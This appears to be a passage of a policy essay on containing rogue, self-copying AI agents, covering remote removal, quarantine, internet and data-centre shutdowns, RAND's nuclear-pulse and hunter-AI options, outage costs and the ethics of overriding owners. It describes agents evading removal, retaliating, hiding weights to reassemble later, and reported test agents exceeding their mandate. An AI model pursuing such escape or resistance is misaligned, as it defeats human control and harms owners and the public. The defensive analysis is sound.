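All the successful removals relied on the malware behaving predictably. Qakbot used a different file name on every computer, but it calculated the name by a fixed formula, and the uninstaller used the same kind of calculation to find the running program. Two copies of an AI agent might install themselves differently because each would choose a method that suited its machine. A copy might also write a small conventional program to restore it after removal. A removal tool that works in the laboratory could therefore miss much of what it was meant to find. Responders could send a specialised AI to investigate each host, but this would put a second autonomous agent on the owner's machine. AI agents also lack a reliable equivalent of Coreflood's stop command.

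Copies on neighbouring machines could quickly reinfect a cleaned one. KV-botnet's operators spent days trying to retake their routers. In Air and colleagues' experiment, an agent needed about 54 minutes to set up a copy on a new server. If a hospital had 20 infected machines and its staff cleaned them one at a time, the first might be infected again before they had finished the third. It would be safer to quarantine all 20, clean and repair them, and reconnect them only when none still had a copy. But the hospital would then have to do without all 20 at once, which may put patients at more risk than cleaning the machines one at a time.

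### Evidence that disappears with the agent

The FBI could copy a web shell before deleting it because the file was tiny. Copying a 119-gigabyte weight file over a home connection that sends 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours, and copies from 10,000 hosts would fill 1.2 million gigabytes. Responders shouldn't need most of these copies. If the weights are the same everywhere, they can keep one full copy and record a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) for each of the others. A different fingerprint would show that someone had altered the weights, and responders should make another full copy only in that case.

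The most useful evidence is the agent's notes and command history, which can show which passwords it stole and which other machines it entered. Some of this record may exist only in working memory and disappear when the program stops. An owner who deletes everything immediately may never learn which passwords to change.

German police could spend three months collecting evidence on Emotet because they had already cut off its operators. Responders can similarly delay removing a quarantined copy of an AI agent if it controls nothing dangerous on its host. If a copy is still spreading, they may have only minutes, and would do better to save only the small files.

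### Retaliation and resistance

Avast and the French police prepared their operation in secret for months. Retadup's operators were making easy money from mining, and Avast feared that if the operators learned of the plan, they would install ransomware on hundreds of thousands of computers for a last profit. When the FBI cleaned another set of routers in early 2024, it temporarily recorded where their traffic was going, but not its contents, to detect any attempt by Russian hackers to interfere, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

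An AI agent that detected a removal might respond within seconds, without waiting for its operators, by copying itself elsewhere, locking the owner out or damaging files. Even without a wish for revenge, an agent determined to finish its task might treat the removal as an obstacle, much as OpenAI's agents replaced the message board that the company's staff had erased. It is unknown how often agents would go further and harm the owner. Recent backups that the machine cannot reach would limit the damage, and hospitals are more likely to have them than households.

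Removing copies without warning gives the agent less chance to react, but it makes it harder to notify owners and test the removal first. Owners who receive a warning can save their work and object to the removal, but an agent that reads their email will see the warning too. Engineers normally try a new program on a few machines before sending it to thousands, and those first removals could alert the remaining copies. If responders skip the trial, one mistake could reach every owner on the same day, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update. The best compromise may be to begin with volunteers, as the FBI did when it deleted Coreflood. Responders could phone a few owners, disconnect their machines and test the removal there, so that a copy that notices can't alert the others.

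## Measures that would disrupt everyone

Responders can only clean machines they have found. If copies of an agent multiply too fast or hide too well to be found, responders can still disable something that many hosts share, such as a data centre, a country's internet connection or the power supply, without identifying each host. This also cuts off everyone else who depends on it, and most of those people have no agent on their machines.

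*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts disruptive measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes closing cloud regions and disrupting networks. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests using a measure only when the agent's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do.

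### Data centres, cloud regions and countries

Suppose responders learn that GPU servers in one data centre are directing many of the 10,000 hosts, but can't tell which servers. Cutting the building's outside power might not stop them, because data centres have backup systems to keep their machines running (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). The operator would then have to switch off all the servers. Cutting the building's network connections would isolate the copies inside but leave them running. Either switching off the servers or disconnecting the building would interrupt service for every customer there.

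A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area. If responders closed one, large customers with a backup in another region might carry on with little trouble, but small firms often have no such backup. The agent might well have a backup elsewhere. Gruetzemacher expects an agent that has spread beyond one data centre will usually be in many, so closing two or three may rarely be enough. Most of the 10,000 hosts are household devices. Closing a cloud region would stop the agent on those devices only if it relied on models running in that region, as the weaker machines in Guan and colleagues' worm relied on stronger ones.

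*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which policy analysts and current and former American officials played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They counted isolating possibly compromised data centres among the "no-regret" steps, meaning steps worth taking whoever the attacker was. Isolation might badly disrupt many customers, since in the first days almost any data centre could be "possibly compromised". The players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first.

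Cutting a whole country off from the internet is a more familiar measure. Governments deliberately shut down internet access 296 times in 54 countries in 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025). They often did so to control information during protests or elections, which doesn't show that a shutdown would work against an agent. Cutting a country's international connections would stop an agent whose model runs abroad, unless it found another model inside the country. It would also keep copies already in the country from spreading abroad, but they could still spread among domestic machines.

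Some governments slow the internet without cutting it off. At one megabit a second, a 119-gigabyte file of model weights would take 11 days to arrive, while messages and simple payments would still get through. But the 50 kilobytes of text that make up an OpenClaw agent would arrive in under half a second, so slowing the network would work only against agents that carry their weights with them.

### What the RAND paper assumes

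The best-known study of more drastic measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) by Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation. It examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue AI. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

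The paper assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that authorities have established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people in general and to the continuity of the US government. Vermeer has in mind an AI that is built into important systems, can affect the physical world and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. Such an agent would be far more dangerous than any seen in 2026.

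Vermeer considers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone and quickly. This rules out cutting power to particular data centres, dividing up networks, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer also leaves out attacking power stations or computing facilities with bombs or high-powered microwaves, because this would be hard to do worldwide. Vermeer's pessimism therefore applies to a few last resorts, and a coordinated response by many countries might do better.

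### A nuclear explosion in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse is very short and induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic parts connected to the antenna. A slower part of the pulse can badly damage the power grid.

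One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get a weak pulse. Only about 100,000 square kilometres directly underneath would get more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long. An agent could use the gaps to move copies to places that had not yet been hit.

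Even inside the target area, the effect is uncertain. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Large computing facilities, probably the main targets, may be better shielded than most buildings. Vermeer thinks the effect probably can't be known without setting off a pulse to test it.

Long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so the power grid would be especially vulnerable. The attack could leave many of the servers undamaged while cutting power to hospitals and the people trying to remove the agent. If the agent had backups or shielded robots, it might recover before they did. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own weapons.

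Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know where the agent's machines are, they would do better to cut the power there. Otherwise, they would have to damage most of the world's electronics and hope that the agent's machines were among them.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt one, which could be combined.

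| Method | What responders would have to control | How a capable agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send data | Most or all of the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system | 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States | Use numerical addresses, or saved copies of the records |
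| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred cables | Use satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of these companies, and the US government has no obvious way to make foreign ones take part. Automatic safeguards at other networks might also treat the change as a fault and try to reverse it.

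The domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, would be easier for the United States to disrupt. Saved records would keep many names working at first, but after a day most lookups would probably fail. This would probably hinder people much more than the agent, because people would be unable to reach most websites, while an agent could keep a list of the numerical addresses it needs.

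Physical disconnection would be harder to evade. A few exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another, handle a very large share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible in the time available. The remaining connections would be too slow to be of much use for sending weight files, but an agent could still send orders to its copies, which takes very little capacity.

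Like quarantine, even a perfect shutdown would only contain resident copies, and people would then have to remove them without using the internet.

### Specialised AI sent against the agent

Vermeer's remaining option is to release AI tools that spread to the agent's hosts. One version, "digital vermin", would use up the hosts' processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the agent. The vermin would have to break into machines and adapt faster than the agent could remove them. Ideally they would also have an off switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the agent might find and use it. A computer full of vermin may be no more useful to its owner than one with an agent on it. Without an off switch, the vermin could also keep running after the emergency was over.

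The other version, "hunter/killer AI", would find the agent and delete it. Like the counter-worm, it would enter machines without their owners' permission, but it would be more capable. It would have to beat the agent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because the agent wouldn't be bound by the restrictions placed on the hunter.

Hunters could draw on the computing power of data centres, while the agent would have only what it could steal. This advantage would be enormous against an agent on household devices, which have little computing power even in very large numbers. But extra computing power is of limited use if the agent has already fixed the weakness a hunter would use to get in.

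Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options. The incidents of 2026 leave little doubt that AI agents can break into well-run systems, which strengthens part of the case for these tools. The incidents also make it harder to trust a hunter. During security tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked companies that nobody had meant them to attack, and a hunter would have permission to break into far more machines.

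Vermeer suggests that responders could use the options in layers, for example by sending AI tools first, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would use hunters later, after infrastructure shutdowns had contained the agent, because shutdowns can more quickly cut off what it needs. But hunters travel over the same networks as the agent, which makes this order difficult. If responders disconnect the hosts first, the hunters can't reach them, but the agent may also be able to use any channel left open for the hunters.

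### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

Nobody has shut down the global internet, but the faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of the harm a sudden, widespread disruption can cause. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than one percent of all Windows machines. The effects were large because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run essential services.

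*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or about a third. It examined nearly 1,100 internet-based services and linked 239 of them to direct patient care. These figures don't measure harm to patients, which is hard to assess even after a deliberate attack. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that admissions fell at infected hospitals and that five of them had to send emergency patients elsewhere. It found no reported rise in deaths, but calls deaths a crude measure of harm.

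The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of these companies had disruptions and lost an average of $43.6 million each, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). All the airlines on the list were affected. Delta's chief executive put its cost at $500 million, Fortune reported. Health care companies lost the most in total, an estimated $1.94 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion.

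Parametrix's chief executive said worldwide losses could reach $15 billion, of which insurance would cover $1.5 to $3 billion, according to Neowin. The $15 billion works out to nearly $1,800 for each computer that crashed. This figure can't simply be multiplied by the number of computers in the world, because a typical home computer matters less to the economy than an airline's. On the other hand, a passenger in July 2024 could still book with another airline, and an ambulance could go to another hospital, whereas in a global shutdown those alternatives would fail at the same time.

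The outage was also short. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that, according to CrowdStrike, more than 97% of the affected Windows systems were back online by 24 July. Hospitals that have to use emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. If removing the agent took weeks, a shutdown might last that long for every hospital in a region.

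A planned shutdown would have some advantages over the CrowdStrike outage. Responders could warn hospitals and airlines a few hours ahead, though the agent might see the warning too. The computers would still work, so nobody would have to repair them before reconnection.

### Whether these measures could ever be worth it

A common objection is that such measures would do more harm than most of the agents they might stop. This is clearly true of the agents known so far. The Medicare breach had a relatively minor impact, and Hugging Face cleared its own servers within days. Even a much worse agent might not justify a shutdown. Amodei warned that a persistent botnet could do billions of dollars in damage, ABC News reports. A fault on less than one percent of Windows machines may have cost $15 billion, and a long shutdown of the internet would almost certainly cost much more.

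The objection is weaker for local measures. Closing one data centre for a day might be well worth it if the copies there were directing thousands of others. The objection also doesn't apply to an agent that could kill many people or permanently prevent humans from regaining control, since almost any temporary disruption would be better than that. But the measure would still have to work, because a nuclear pulse that left the agent running would only make the disaster worse.

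These measures are worth studying in advance because somebody is likely to propose them in an emergency. Leaders may shut down domain names without knowing that an agent can do without them, and so cripple their own response. Vermeer's mostly negative findings are useful for this reason. Research might also find narrower options that work better, such as tested plans for isolating one region while keeping its hospitals connected.

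Gruetzemacher argues for preparing society to live through such measures, for instance by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. Leaders would then be more willing to use the measures if they had to, and the preparations would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack. Gruetzemacher adds that preparing might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. This seems less certain, since an agent that expected a shutdown might act sooner or hide more copies.

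Building the means to carry out a shutdown is riskier than studying one. Vermeer notes that a quick physical disconnection would require significant changes to the internet's infrastructure. Once a central switch existed, a criminal, a hostile state or the agent itself could try to use it. Governments might also use it for other purposes, as the hundreds of shutdowns in 2024 suggest. Local switches that people must operate by hand would be slower but much harder to abuse.

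### Working without a network, and restoring it

Responders would need the internet to compare evidence, warn owners and send out repairs, and many of their phone calls travel over it too. In Smith and colleagues' exercises, many players said that the United States would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan. They thought the country had not done the necessary thinking. They also wanted rapid cooperation with China if a rogue agent was responsible, but a very different response if China was. Cutting international connections before establishing who was responsible would make it harder to find out.

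*RAND's Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents (2025)* recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures and that governments improve coordination across borders. Both are much easier to arrange while the network is working. Responders could agree beforehand on radio frequencies, meeting places and who may order a reconnection. They could also store repair software at each site.

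Repairs would be slow without an internet connection. After the CrowdStrike outage, the technicians who repaired computers by hand could look up the instructions online, and the remedy was simple, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* reports that industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover, while cloud systems recovered quickly. An internet shutdown could reverse this, because a firm that keeps everything in the cloud couldn't reach any of it until the connection returned.

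Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift the measures before they have removed the agent, they will have to start over. An agent could prepare for this by hiding parts of its weights on household devices and leaving a small program to follow the news and reassemble the agent when reports suggested that the emergency was ending. The surest way to prevent this is to keep the network disconnected or replace the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage was close to existential.

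It would be more practical to reconnect one repaired region at a time and watch for new infections before reconnecting the next. If a single copy survived and doubled every three days, there would be only about ten copies after ten days, few enough to miss among millions of machines. Each extra week of watching would make a hidden outbreak easier to detect, but hospitals, shops and airlines in the regions still waiting would be offline for that week.

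## Weighing harm to owners against the danger of waiting

Shutdowns, quarantines and deletions all harm people who had no part in releasing the agent, but leaving it alone may harm other people far more. Responders therefore need to know when they may override an owner's objections and roughly how much harm each choice would do.

### Why responders may override an owner's objections

The moral case for acting on a stranger's computer runs as follows:

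1. Owners have a claim that other people not enter, change or disconnect their machines without consent.
2. The owners of the hosts did not create the threat, so they have not lost this claim through wrongdoing.
3. Other people may override the claim to prevent a much greater harm, if no milder means will do (necessity) and the harm they impose is not excessive for the good it achieves (proportionality).
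4. Some measures against some agents meet these conditions.
5. Responders may then act without consent, but they owe the owner something afterwards.

Consent removes most of the difficulty, as when the FBI deleted Coreflood for victims who had agreed in writing. With 10,000 hosts, though, many owners won't answer in time. Responders can reasonably guess that these owners would agree to the deletion of one malicious file, since hardly anyone wants an intruder on their computer. That guess is a poor one if removal might destroy a student's only copy of a thesis, because the student might prefer to put up with the agent for another day.

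Some owners will refuse help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses a similar case, in which a man is beating his five adult children, four of whom refuse help. Many people think a neighbour may still step in to protect the one who accepts it. On one view, the neighbour must ignore the benefit to the other four when judging how much force is proportionate. If that is right, owners can decline protection for themselves, but not on behalf of the people their machines are attacking.

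The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the best-known example of an overridden claim in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked, empty cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is plainly justified but still owes the owner for the broken window, the food and the furniture. To explain how both can be true, he uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating a right, which is doing so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it, because breaking in was justified.

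Almost everyone thinks of the hiker's payment as a debt. Feinberg argues that it would be only a kindness if property rights had a built-in exception for emergencies, because the hiker would then not have acted against any right. Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, explains such cases roughly by appeal to such an exception. The disagreement matters to the owners of the 10,000 machines. If responders ruined someone's laptop and the owner's rights had lapsed in the emergency, the owner could hope for sympathy but could not demand payment. Feinberg's account seems closer to what most people would say about the laptop.

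The hiker's situation was much simpler than the responders'. The danger was certain, breaking in was sure to help, and the hiker could see what furniture was there. Responders act on thousands of machines whose contents they don't know, against a danger they can only estimate. Himma argues that nobody may rely on necessity without adequate reason to believe that each of its conditions holds, including that the action is reasonably likely to work.

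Himma applied this test to companies that trace an attack by entering the hijacked computers it came through. The intrusion is slight and catching criminals is important, but Himma concluded that private companies should not normally do it, mainly because skilled attackers go through so many machines that the trace would probably fail. Himma expected tracing technology to improve and accepted that better tools might change this conclusion. In *Targeting the innocent* (2004), Himma also rejected more aggressive counter-attacks. Remote removal has a better record than tracing, but only against conventional malware, so responders would have to test it on an AI agent before claiming that it was likely to work.

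### When the owner's machine is part of the attack

The cabin was no danger to anybody, whereas a hijacked router may be attacking a bank. Does this weaken the owner's claim?

Someone who deliberately tries to kill you has no grounds for complaint if you fight back, and you owe them nothing for the injury. Philosophers say the attacker is liable to the harm. Innocent people keep their rights, so harming them needs a lesser-evil justification, which requires the good to be much greater than the harm. The injured person usually still has a claim to compensation.

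Philosophers disagree about whether you may kill an innocent person who threatens your life. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines that a villain pushes a man off a cliff above your house. The man will land on you, killing you but surviving himself, unless you shift your awning so that he falls to his death on the road. Thomson thinks you may shift it because he will otherwise kill you, whether or not he is at fault. McMahan (2018) holds that someone who isn't responsible for the threat they pose has forfeited no more rights than a bystander has.

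Both sides could agree about a television box, because the box itself is the threat, its owner is elsewhere, and stopping it doesn't require killing anyone. Their disagreement would affect how much damage responders may do and whether they must pay for it. Under section 228 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* (LawEuro), someone may damage a thing that itself poses a danger if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. If the thing is harmless, section 904 requires the threatened harm to be far greater than the damage, and the owner can claim compensation (de la Durantaye, 2014, *Of Ships and Storms, and Damaged Docks*).

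A single computer can contain both property that is part of the threat and property that is not. The agent's own files are part of the threat, and the owner has no interest in keeping them. The processor is part of the threat while it runs the agent, but the owner also needs it. Family photographs on the same disk are harmless. Deleting the agent is therefore easier to justify than switching off the computer for a week, and wiping the whole disk is harder to justify than either.

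Measures that affect uninfected machines need an even stronger case. Thomson describes several ways of wronging a bystander to save yourself, such as diverting a runaway trolley onto the bystander, using the bystander as a shield, or knocking the bystander off a narrow bridge as you run away. Her examples involve killing, but responders could do milder versions of each. If they drive the agent off a bank's network and onto household devices, the households suffer in the bank's place. A counter-worm that spreads from an owner's laptop uses the laptop as equipment. Closing a data centre to stop a few copies harms all the other customers because they are in the way. Many philosophers think that using people is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. If so, responders would need a better reason to release a counter-worm than to run an ordinary removal that did the same damage.

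### Owners who left their machines insecure

Many hosts will be computers whose owners never updated them or never changed the factory password. Lin (2016), in *Ethics of Hacking Back*, points out that people often hold robbery victims partly responsible if they left the door unlocked. By the same argument, the owner of a hijacked computer isn't entirely innocent, because everybody should know about malware by now. Lin also raises the objection that this blames the victim, and doesn't take a side.

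Two cases from the philosophy of self-defence help separate careless owners from unlucky ones. In one, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. In the other, a terrorist has secretly wired someone's phone so that the next call will set off a bomb. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive harm because they chose to take the known risk of driving, but the person with the phone isn't, because they had no reason to suspect anything. Critics reply that the cases differ only in degree, and that no one should lose their protection against being killed through bad luck in an ordinary activity.

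A family that bought an XCPE television box with a backdoor already installed is like the person with the phone. A firm that ignored a year of update notices is more like the driver, though probably more to blame, since the driver took every precaution. But the firm did not choose to attack anybody, and many equally careless firms were luckier. Manufacturers that sell devices with a backdoor or a fixed password are usually more responsible than the people who buy them. It seems fair to reduce the compensation of an owner who ignored clear warnings, but carelessness is a much weaker reason for doing extra damage to the machine.

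A credible warning can change how much harm an owner is liable to bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who could easily pull a drowning man out of a river but refuses because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Some philosophers think her refusal makes her liable to a much greater cost, such as losing a finger, if that is needed to save him. Others think she is liable only to the cost she already had a duty to bear. Suppose a household knows its television box is attacking a clinic and refuses to unplug it. Even on the second view, responders may cut the box off, since this costs the household no more than unplugging it would have. On the first view, they might also be allowed to wipe it. Neither view applies to an owner who deleted the warning because they thought it was a scam.

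### When a milder measure is good enough

Whether a harmful measure is necessary depends on how likely it and the milder alternatives are to work. If it were enough that a milder measure might fail, responders could call any measure necessary. Suppose you can stop an attacker by killing him, with a 90% chance of success, or by breaking his arm. If breaking his arm has only a 10% chance of saving you, killing him probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him may not. Similarly, if quarantine would contain 80% of the copies and deletion would stop 90%, the damage from deletion has to be worth stopping the extra 10% of copies.

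Responders should also compare targets. Suppose two runaway trolleys are each about to kill five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. The bystander can send the first down an empty track, but diverting the second would kill a workman. It seems clear that the bystander should divert the first, even though killing the workman is the only way to save the second group. Similarly, a team might have time to clean either 1,000 rented servers whose owners have agreed or 1,000 private laptops whose owners haven't. If the servers are at least as useful to the agent, the team should start with them.

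Responders may be to blame for having no milder option. Suppose someone destroys their own Taser and then has only a gun to stop an attacker. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that such earlier choices don't count against people defending themselves from a culpable attacker. If the attacker is not at fault, he argues, those choices make defence harder to justify, though not always wrong. The owners of hosts are mostly not at fault. So a government that never arranged for internet providers to quarantine customers could not excuse remote deletion simply by pointing out that no provider was ready to help. It might still have to use remote deletion, because the people in danger are not to blame for its failure to prepare, but it would owe the owners more.

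### A break-even calculation

Proportionality needs at least a rough estimate of the harm on each side. The numbers in this example are only illustrations.

Let *C* be the total cost of removal to owners, *H* the harm the agent might do, and *p* the chance that it does this harm if responders leave it alone. Let *e* be the share by which removal reduces that chance. The expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, so removal prevents an expected harm of *e* × *p* × *H*. It breaks even when

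*p* = *C* / (*e* × *H*)

Suppose removal costs the 10,000 owners an average of $500 each, or $5 million in total, and halves the chance of a $1 billion harm. Removal breaks even when *p* is 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. If *p* is 2%, removal prevents an expected harm of $10 million, twice what it costs.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes in the example | Cost to owners | Chance of harm at which removal breaks even |
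|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | 1% |
| 92% of alarms are correct | $5.5 million | 1.1% |
| 9% of alarms are correct | $55 million | 11% |
| Removal reduces the chance of harm by only a tenth | $5 million | 5% |
| Responders start a week later, and copies double every three days | $25 million | 5% |
| The harm prevented must be ten times the harm imposed | $5 million | 10% |

In the rows about alarms, responders are assumed to wipe every machine their detector flags. At 9%, that includes about 101,000 unaffected machines. This is worse than the dollar figure alone would indicate, because the owners are bystanders and wiping their computers does nothing to stop the agent.

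The last row is there because lesser-evil justifications require the good to be substantially greater than the harm. The owner's right still counts for something, and many philosophers also think that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. They disagree on how much greater the good has to be. Ten times is a guess, but the required chance of harm rises in proportion to whatever factor is used. If the conclusion changes when the factor goes from two to five, responders should admit that the case is close.

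An average can also hide how unevenly losses are spread. If 9,900 households each lose $100 and 100 small firms each lose $40,100, the average loss is still $500. Some of the firms could go bankrupt, even though the households might hardly notice their losses.

### What responders gain and lose by waiting

Responders who wait may find a way to stop the agent without harming the owners at all. For example, they may learn that the agent's model runs on a company's servers and that the company can stop it. But the agent may do harm or spread in the meantime.

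Suppose responders think there is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous. If it is, it has a 20% chance of doing the $1 billion harm unless somebody stops it. If it isn't, it will do no harm. The overall chance of harm is therefore 2%. Responders could find out which it is by watching for three days, but the number of hosts would double. Or they could quarantine the hosts during those three days, at a cost of $100 per owner.

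| Choice | Expected cost to owners | Expected harm from the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent alone | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Remove it now | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Watch for three days, then remove it only if it is dangerous | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Quarantine it for three days, then remove it only if it is dangerous | $1.5 million | $10 million | $11.5 million |

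Watching first is better than removing the agents immediately here, even though the number of hosts doubles, because nine times out of ten responders find that they can leave the machines alone. But if waiting made removal so much less effective that removal after three days reduced the chance of harm by less than 30%, instead of by half, it would be better to act at once.

The table's figures also hold only if a dangerous agent does nothing harmful in the first three days. If more than about 8 of its 20 percentage points of risk fell in that period, immediate removal would be better than watching. Quarantine would be better than watching if only about one percentage point did, provided that it prevents the harm. The main drawback of quarantine is that responders may learn less about the agent, because they can't see whom it would have contacted.

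If responders wait, the agent can also spread too widely for them to contain. Suppose a team can stop 5,000 copies a day and the number of copies doubles every three days. The team can keep the number from growing only while there are fewer than about 19,000 copies. Starting from 10,000, the agent exceeds that limit in just under three days. If the team spent those three days watching, it would then fall further behind every day, even if it had learned that the agent was dangerous.

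In general, waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime, and it helps most when responders can't reverse the step they are considering but could still take it later. Deleting an owner's files is permanent, for instance, but responders who hold off today can still delete them tomorrow. The same reasoning supports acting quickly when the effects of delay can't be reversed, for instance because the agent is about to copy itself to a country that won't cooperate.

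Secretly watching an agent on someone's computer leaves the owner's passwords and files exposed so that responders can learn things that will mostly help others. This is a moral problem because it comes close to what Thomson calls using a bystander. Telling the owner would solve it, but the agent might read the message. A reasonable compromise would be to watch only a few computers, ideally ones whose owners have agreed by phone, and quarantine the rest.

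If the case for removal is strong, responders may have a duty to act. Most philosophers who have considered the question think that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one but doesn't have to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helen Frowe disagrees, arguing that the ordinary duty to rescue applies if saving the five is justified and requires no sacrifice from the bystander. Her conclusion is easier to accept for a public agency, whose job is to protect people, than for a private bystander. If it does apply to agencies, an agency would have to justify a decision to wait as carefully as a decision to act.

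### Hospital machines

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 hosts are in hospitals, and removing the agent from any one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a patient's death. The chance of a death is then about 5%. American government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the risk to patients adds $500,000 to the total cost, or $50 per machine. Removal then breaks even at a 1.1% chance of harm instead of 1%. The average cost rises only from $500 to $550, so someone who looked only at the average could easily overlook the risk to patients.

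The result is very different if responders consider the hospital machines separately. At a 2% chance of the $1 billion harm, removing the agent everywhere prevents an expected harm of $10 million. If every host contributes equally, removing it from the 50 hospital machines prevents $50,000 of that harm but causes more than $500,000 of harm, about ten times as much, mostly through risk to patients. On the other 9,950 machines, removal still prevents twice as much harm as it causes.

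This comparison understates the danger of leaving the hospital machines alone. If their 50 copies kept doubling every three days, there would be 10,000 again in about 23 days. Responders should use that time to phone each hospital, restrict the infected machines' connections as far as treatment allows, and let the staff choose when to clean the machines. They should not delete anything remotely on a hospital machine unless someone who knows what the machine does is there.

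Sometimes the agent endangers the same patients that removing it would, for example by interfering with a ward's monitors. The hospital can then weigh the two risks as doctors do before an operation, instead of deciding whether to risk patients' lives for the sake of strangers. Removal may be the safer choice even if it is dangerous.

People disagree about whether preventing property losses can justify any risk of death. Many philosophers think that no number of small losses is as bad as a death. On this view, sparing a million people $1,000 each would not justify killing anyone. Yet governments routinely accept small risks to life for economic reasons, such as when they set speed limits. Drivers take that risk in return for the benefits of driving, whereas a patient gains little from the removal of an agent that threatens only banks, and cannot choose another hospital during an emergency.

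### What responders owe afterwards

If Feinberg is right, responders who rightly override an owner's claims still owe that owner at least an explanation, an expression of regret and payment for the damage. Paying also makes the next intervention easier to justify, since an owner who is quickly repaid in full suffers much less harm. Money can't replace a patient's life or the only copy of a thesis, so a promise to pay doesn't give responders permission to risk losses like these.

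Responders need not always pay compensation. Bazargan-Forward argues in *Compensation and Necessity in War* that the duty to compensate may fall on the side whose unjust aggression made the harm necessary. For an escaped agent, this suggests that a criminal who released it or a careless developer should pay. These people may be impossible to find or have no money, and there may be nobody responsible for a particular copy of an open-weight model. The owner's loss is the same in all these cases, and the public would then be the natural source of payment because it got the protection.

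Bazargan-Forward also argues that a military strike can become impermissible afterwards, if those who owe compensation to its innocent victims fail to pay. The idea that a later failure could change the morality of a past act sounds odd, but the practical lesson is less so. Removing the agent and paying the owners is a different plan from removing it and leaving them to bear the losses, and only the first may be justified. Responders should therefore secure the money before they act. In the example, they would need $5 million to prevent an expected harm of $10 million. If those who stand to benefit would rather not spend $5 million of their own, they have little reason to expect the owners to.

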